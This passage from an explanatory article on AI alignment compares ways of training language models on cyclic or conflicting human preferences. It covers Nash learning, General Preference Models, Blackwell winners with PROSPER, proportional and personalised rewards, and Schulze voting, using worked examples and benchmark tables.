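3. The preference model compares the two, and training makes the responses that win more likely.

The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. For one prompt with a fixed list of responses, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery. Developers usually keep a penalty for drifting from the original model, so the result lies between the lottery and the original model's behavior.

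*Jackpot!* tested the idea with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and one prompt asking for its favourite colour. The training data were 2,048 comparisons by simulated people in three equal groups, whose rankings of red, green and blue formed a Condorcet cycle. After self-play training, the model gave each colour about a third of the time. After RLHF, it always answered green. The colours had equal support, but small chance differences in training can give one a slightly higher reward, and strong optimisation then makes the model choose it every time.

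The experiment shows that self-play can reach the right lottery in a very simple case. A model with no preference would also choose each option a third of the time, so an uneven cycle like that of the 100 annotators would be a better test. To reach 68, 9 and 23 percent, the model would have to learn which option each majority favors and by how much.

Training may also keep circling through A, C and B, as it could with frequently updated rewards. Huang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for their own self-play method, but it applies to the average of all the versions produced during training, so a developer who releases only the last version doesn't get that guarantee.

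Liu and colleagues see Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without a drift penalty or ties, it produces a mixture of responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. This gives minorities limited protection, because it depends on whether the majority preferences form a cycle and not on how large the minority is. For example, if annotators split 51 to 49 between two responses, the trained model produces only the response that the 51 prefer.

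### Preference models that can store a cycle

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles. Early ones had to read every pair of responses together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduced this to one reading per response with their General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, response $i$ gets two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the predicted log-odds that it beats response $j$ are

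$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - a_j b_i.$$

If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to $a_i - a_j$, a difference in scores, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. The formula also allows cycles. If each pair of numbers is drawn as a hand on a clock, a response beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it. With hands of length 1 at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, 12 beats 4, 4 beats 8 and 8 beats 12, each about 70 percent of the time. Longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern of preferences over a finite set of responses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to an older theory that generalised von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility to allow cycles.

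On a dataset built to contain cycles, the General Preference Model predicted almost every preference correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. This shows that the General Preference Model can represent cyclic preferences, but it doesn't show that cycles are common in ordinary preference data.

Huang and colleagues found a weakness in this design. Suppose a fourth response is better than all three members of a cycle. In the clock picture, the other three hands would have to lie within half a turn ahead of it, but hands that form a cycle never fit into half a turn. Longer lists make room for the fourth response in many cases, but for any fixed length there is a cycle that leaves no room. Their solution is to add an ordinary score $r$ to the cyclic part:

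$$s(i \succ j) = \underbrace{r_i - r_j}_{\text{score}} + \underbrace{v_i^{\top} W v_j}_{\text{cyclic part}}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the list of numbers for response $i$, and $W$ is a matrix that makes the cyclic part change sign when the two responses swap places. The cyclic part is bounded, so a response with a high enough score beats every response in the cycle.

The preferences of the 100 annotators divide neatly in this way if the three responses count equally (figures are rounded).

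| Comparison | Score | Cyclic part | Log-odds | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.25 | +0.65 | 0.41 | 60% |
| B over C | +0.74 | +0.65 | 1.39 | 80% |
| C over A | −0.49 | +0.65 | 0.16 | 54% |

The score alone ranks B first, A second and C last, as ordinary reward fitting does. The cyclic part restores what reward fitting loses, including the majority preference for A over B.

On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones, the combined model did slightly better than either part alone. The table gives average accuracy, using the better result where a model had two list lengths.

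| Base model | Score only | Cyclic model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Huang and colleagues also used these preference models to train a language model. Their training schedule relies mostly on the score at first and gradually brings in the cyclic part. With the Gemma-based preference models, the trained model won 46.8 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which a judge model compares answers with a reference. Training with scores alone reached 40.9 percent. That is a useful gain, but it can't all be credited to representing cycles, because both the preference model and the schedule changed. The score and the cyclic part also separate less cleanly in practice than in the table for the 100 annotators. Huang and colleagues found signs that the cyclic part had absorbed some of the ordinary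 ranking, so its size isn't a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

A preference model of this kind can represent a cycle, but the developer still needs a lottery or some other rule to choose a response. The model will also represent a cycle caused by uneven attention as accurately as one caused by a real conflict of values.

### Several criteria at once

The methods so far combine the criteria before the game begins. Another approach keeps them separate and requires the model to do well on each one. It looks for a Blackwell winner, named after the mathematician David Blackwell. The opponent chooses both a competing response and the criterion for comparing it with the model's. A Blackwell winner is the mixture of responses that does best against the opponent's most damaging choice.

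Of the three responses about a business plan, A is the most accurate, B the kindest and C the briefest. Suppose the judge records only which response is better on each criterion and counts identical responses as a tie. The opponent can always pick a criterion and give the best response on it, so the model avoids losing only when it gives the same response. Its best strategy is to give each response a third of the time, although C scores 3 out of 10 for accuracy. If the developer removed brevity from the criteria, the model would do best to give A and B half the time each and never C. Whoever writes the criteria can therefore decide which responses the model ever gives.

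In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues propose a milder version, the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. The opponent pays a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, which stops it from finding an extreme response that makes every strategy look bad. For a single prompt, the trained model $\pi$ solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{k}\; \min_{\pi'} \Big[ P_k(\pi \succ \pi') + \tau\, D(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_0) \Big],$$

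where $\pi'$ is the opponent, $P_k(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that the judge prefers the model's response on criterion $k$, $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty.

Self-play doesn't carry over to this problem, because with several criteria it matters whether the model or the opponent moves first. But the penalty makes it possible to calculate the best opponent directly, without training a second model. The algorithm, called PROSPER, repeats these steps:

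1. For each prompt, draw responses from the current model and from the original one.
2. Have a judge model compare them on each item of a checklist written for that prompt.
3. Give more weight to the original model's responses that the current model has most trouble beating.
4. Find the checklist item on which the current model does worst.
5. Make responses that do well on that item more likely.

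Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PROSPER and, for comparison, on a weighted sum of checklist scores. They also tried PROSPER with a single verdict on the whole checklist, and tested every version on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

| Training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, corrected for style | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 |
| Weighted checklist | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 |
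| PROSPER, overall verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 |

PROSPER beats the weighted checklist by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard, but by only 2.2 after the correction for style, so part of its lead comes from how the answers look. On AlpacaEval, PROSPER with an overall verdict did almost as well as the full method, which suggests that keeping the criteria separate contributes little to the gain there. On five tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, the average score fell slightly, from 72.6 to 71.7.

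None of these gains shows that the model treats different values more fairly. One language model wrote the checklists, another compared the responses during training, and a third judged the results. Testing fairness would require checking whether people who care most about different criteria are each satisfied with the answers. The worst-case rule also involves a value judgement, because it puts all the weight on the model's weakest item, even if that item matters far less to the user than the others. If a chatbot's answers are accurate but a little long, training will focus on shortening them.

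### Proportional and mixed models

If annotators disagree because they hold different views, a developer might want the model to express each view about as often as people hold it. Kim and colleagues designed a method for this, which they call population-proportional alignment. For each response, it finds the comparison in which the response does worst and takes the share of annotators who preferred it there, $u_i$. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it in every comparison, so its first-choice supporters can't outnumber $u_i$. The model then gives each response with probability

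$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n}.$$

With the 100 annotators, A's worst result is 46 percent, B's is 40 and C's is 20. These give probabilities of 43, 38 and 19 percent, close to the 40, 40 and 20 percent of annotators who rank each response first.

The method can't always come this close, because pooled comparisons don't reveal first choices. Suppose half of a group rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is then split 50 to 50, as it would be if half ranked them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. But B is nobody's favourite in the first group and the favourite of half the second. Recording two answers from each person would distinguish the groups, because people who prefer A to B also prefer B to C in the first group but prefer C to B in the second. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that two comparisons per annotator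 can be enough to recover the full spread of preferences, under some assumptions about their form.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Every film's share of the recommendations was at least 49 percent of the share of people who ranked it first. Under both RLHF and Nash learning, the lowest such ratio was zero. The proportional method's recommendations were less popular, however. People preferred them to a random film 60 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for RLHF. A setting lets developers move gradually from proportional shares towards always choosing a Condorcet winner, but Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee both.

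Proportional shares seem suitable for choosing films but not for answering factual questions. If 10 percent of annotators rank an answer containing a false claim first, the model may give that answer about 10 percent of the time. The method also guarantees a share only to first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second is guaranteed none.

Another method represents disagreement with several reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) requires that, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score one higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. Five equally weighted functions almost achieve this for the 100 annotators. Two rank the responses A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. As with the annotators, 60 percent rank A above B and 80 percent rank B above C,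 but 60 percent rank C above A, compared with 54 percent of annotators. Each function's ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined.

Halpern and colleagues prove that, in general, a small set of reward functions can closely match the annotators' shares, and that developers can remove extreme functions without losing much accuracy. The researchers build the set by training one reward model at a time on the disagreement that earlier models do not capture. In their experiments, the set matched the shares better than the best possible single reward. But the functions need not correspond to real groups of people, since many different sets produce the same shares. And because each function ranks the responses, no set can reproduce a pattern that fails the triangle test, such as a cycle of three 70 percent majorities.

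The developer then trains a separate language model on each reward function and has to decide how to use the models. The system could show the user several answers or merge them into one statement. It could also pick the model that best fits what the user says they want, or pick one at random. The next table compares picking a model at random with the other methods, assuming that training has no drift penalty and reaches its goal exactly.

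| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards fitted to pooled comparisons | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 68% | 9% | 23% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Five reward functions, picked at random | 40% | 40% | 20% |

All four use the same annotators' preferences. Showing several answers seems the best option for a moral question, because it leaves the choice to the user and doesn't hide the disagreement. It works less well when an answer is wrong, or when an AI agent has to take a single action, such as sending an email. Removing extreme views requires someone to set a cutoff, which could exclude a small community's unusual but reasonable position.

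### Personal models

Personalisation goes further and gives every user their own reward function. Few people would answer enough questions to train a separate model, so these methods usually assume that everyone's preferences combine a few common patterns in different proportions. A handful of comparisons is then enough to estimate a user's proportions and adjust a shared model. If this worked perfectly, each of the 100 annotators would get their first choice (A for 40 of them, B for 40 and C for 20), and the majority cycle would no longer matter.

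A personal model removes only cycles that come from combining different people's preferences. It doesn't help the coffee drinker, whose cycle is within their own preferences, or a user whose preferences change with the alternatives. Its answers may also repeat what the user already believes. Halpern and colleagues mention the risk of echo chambers in both the survey and the paper on reward functions. The paper gives this risk as one reason to prefer a small set of models to one for each person.

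Personalisation also doesn't settle decisions that people have to make together. Suppose the elderly father's three children each have a personal chatbot, and one recommends caring for him at home, another hiring a carer and the third a nursing home. Each child gets advice that suits them, but the family has to choose one arrangement, and the children's rankings may still form a cycle. The same problem arises for rules that affect people other than the user. If the rule is about whether a chatbot may reveal someone's secret, that person has an interest in the answer, whatever the user prefers.

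### Openly chosen voting rules

For shared decisions, a group can agree on a voting rule in advance and apply it openly. The survey includes the Habermas Machine, an AI system that Google DeepMind developed to help groups find common ground on political questions. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and the system predicts how each member would rank them. It then uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that always produces a transitive result, to combine the predicted rankings. Members can criticise the winning draft before the system revises it.

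The Schulze method looks at chains of majorities as well as direct comparisons. A chain is only as strong as its smallest majority, and one option ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. For the 100 annotators:

- A beats B directly with 60 votes. The strongest chain from B to A goes through C, and its smallest majority is 54, so A ranks above B.
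- A reaches C through B with a strength of 60. C beats A directly with only 54 votes, so A ranks above C.
- B beats C directly with 80 votes. The chain from C to B through A has a strength of 54, so B ranks above C.

The Schulze method and ranked pairs both produce the ranking A, B, C here, overruling only the smallest majority. Like Borda, the Schulze method violates Arrow's independence condition.

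The Schulze method therefore imposes a ranking, just as reward fitting does, but the two differ in who chooses the rule and when. A group that has agreed to the rule can check the count, see which majority was overruled, and adopt another rule next time. The Habermas Machine weakens this advantage because it uses predicted rankings, which can differ from how members would have ranked the drafts themselves. Letting members reject the final statement is a partial safeguard.

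A developer can't convene a group to vote on each of the millions of prompts a chatbot receives. The developer could apply the Schulze method to a sample of prompts and train a reward model on the results, but that model would have to predict the group's verdict on every other prompt. An open vote is more practical for a short list of general questions, such as when a chatbot should present several views and when it may choose between them.
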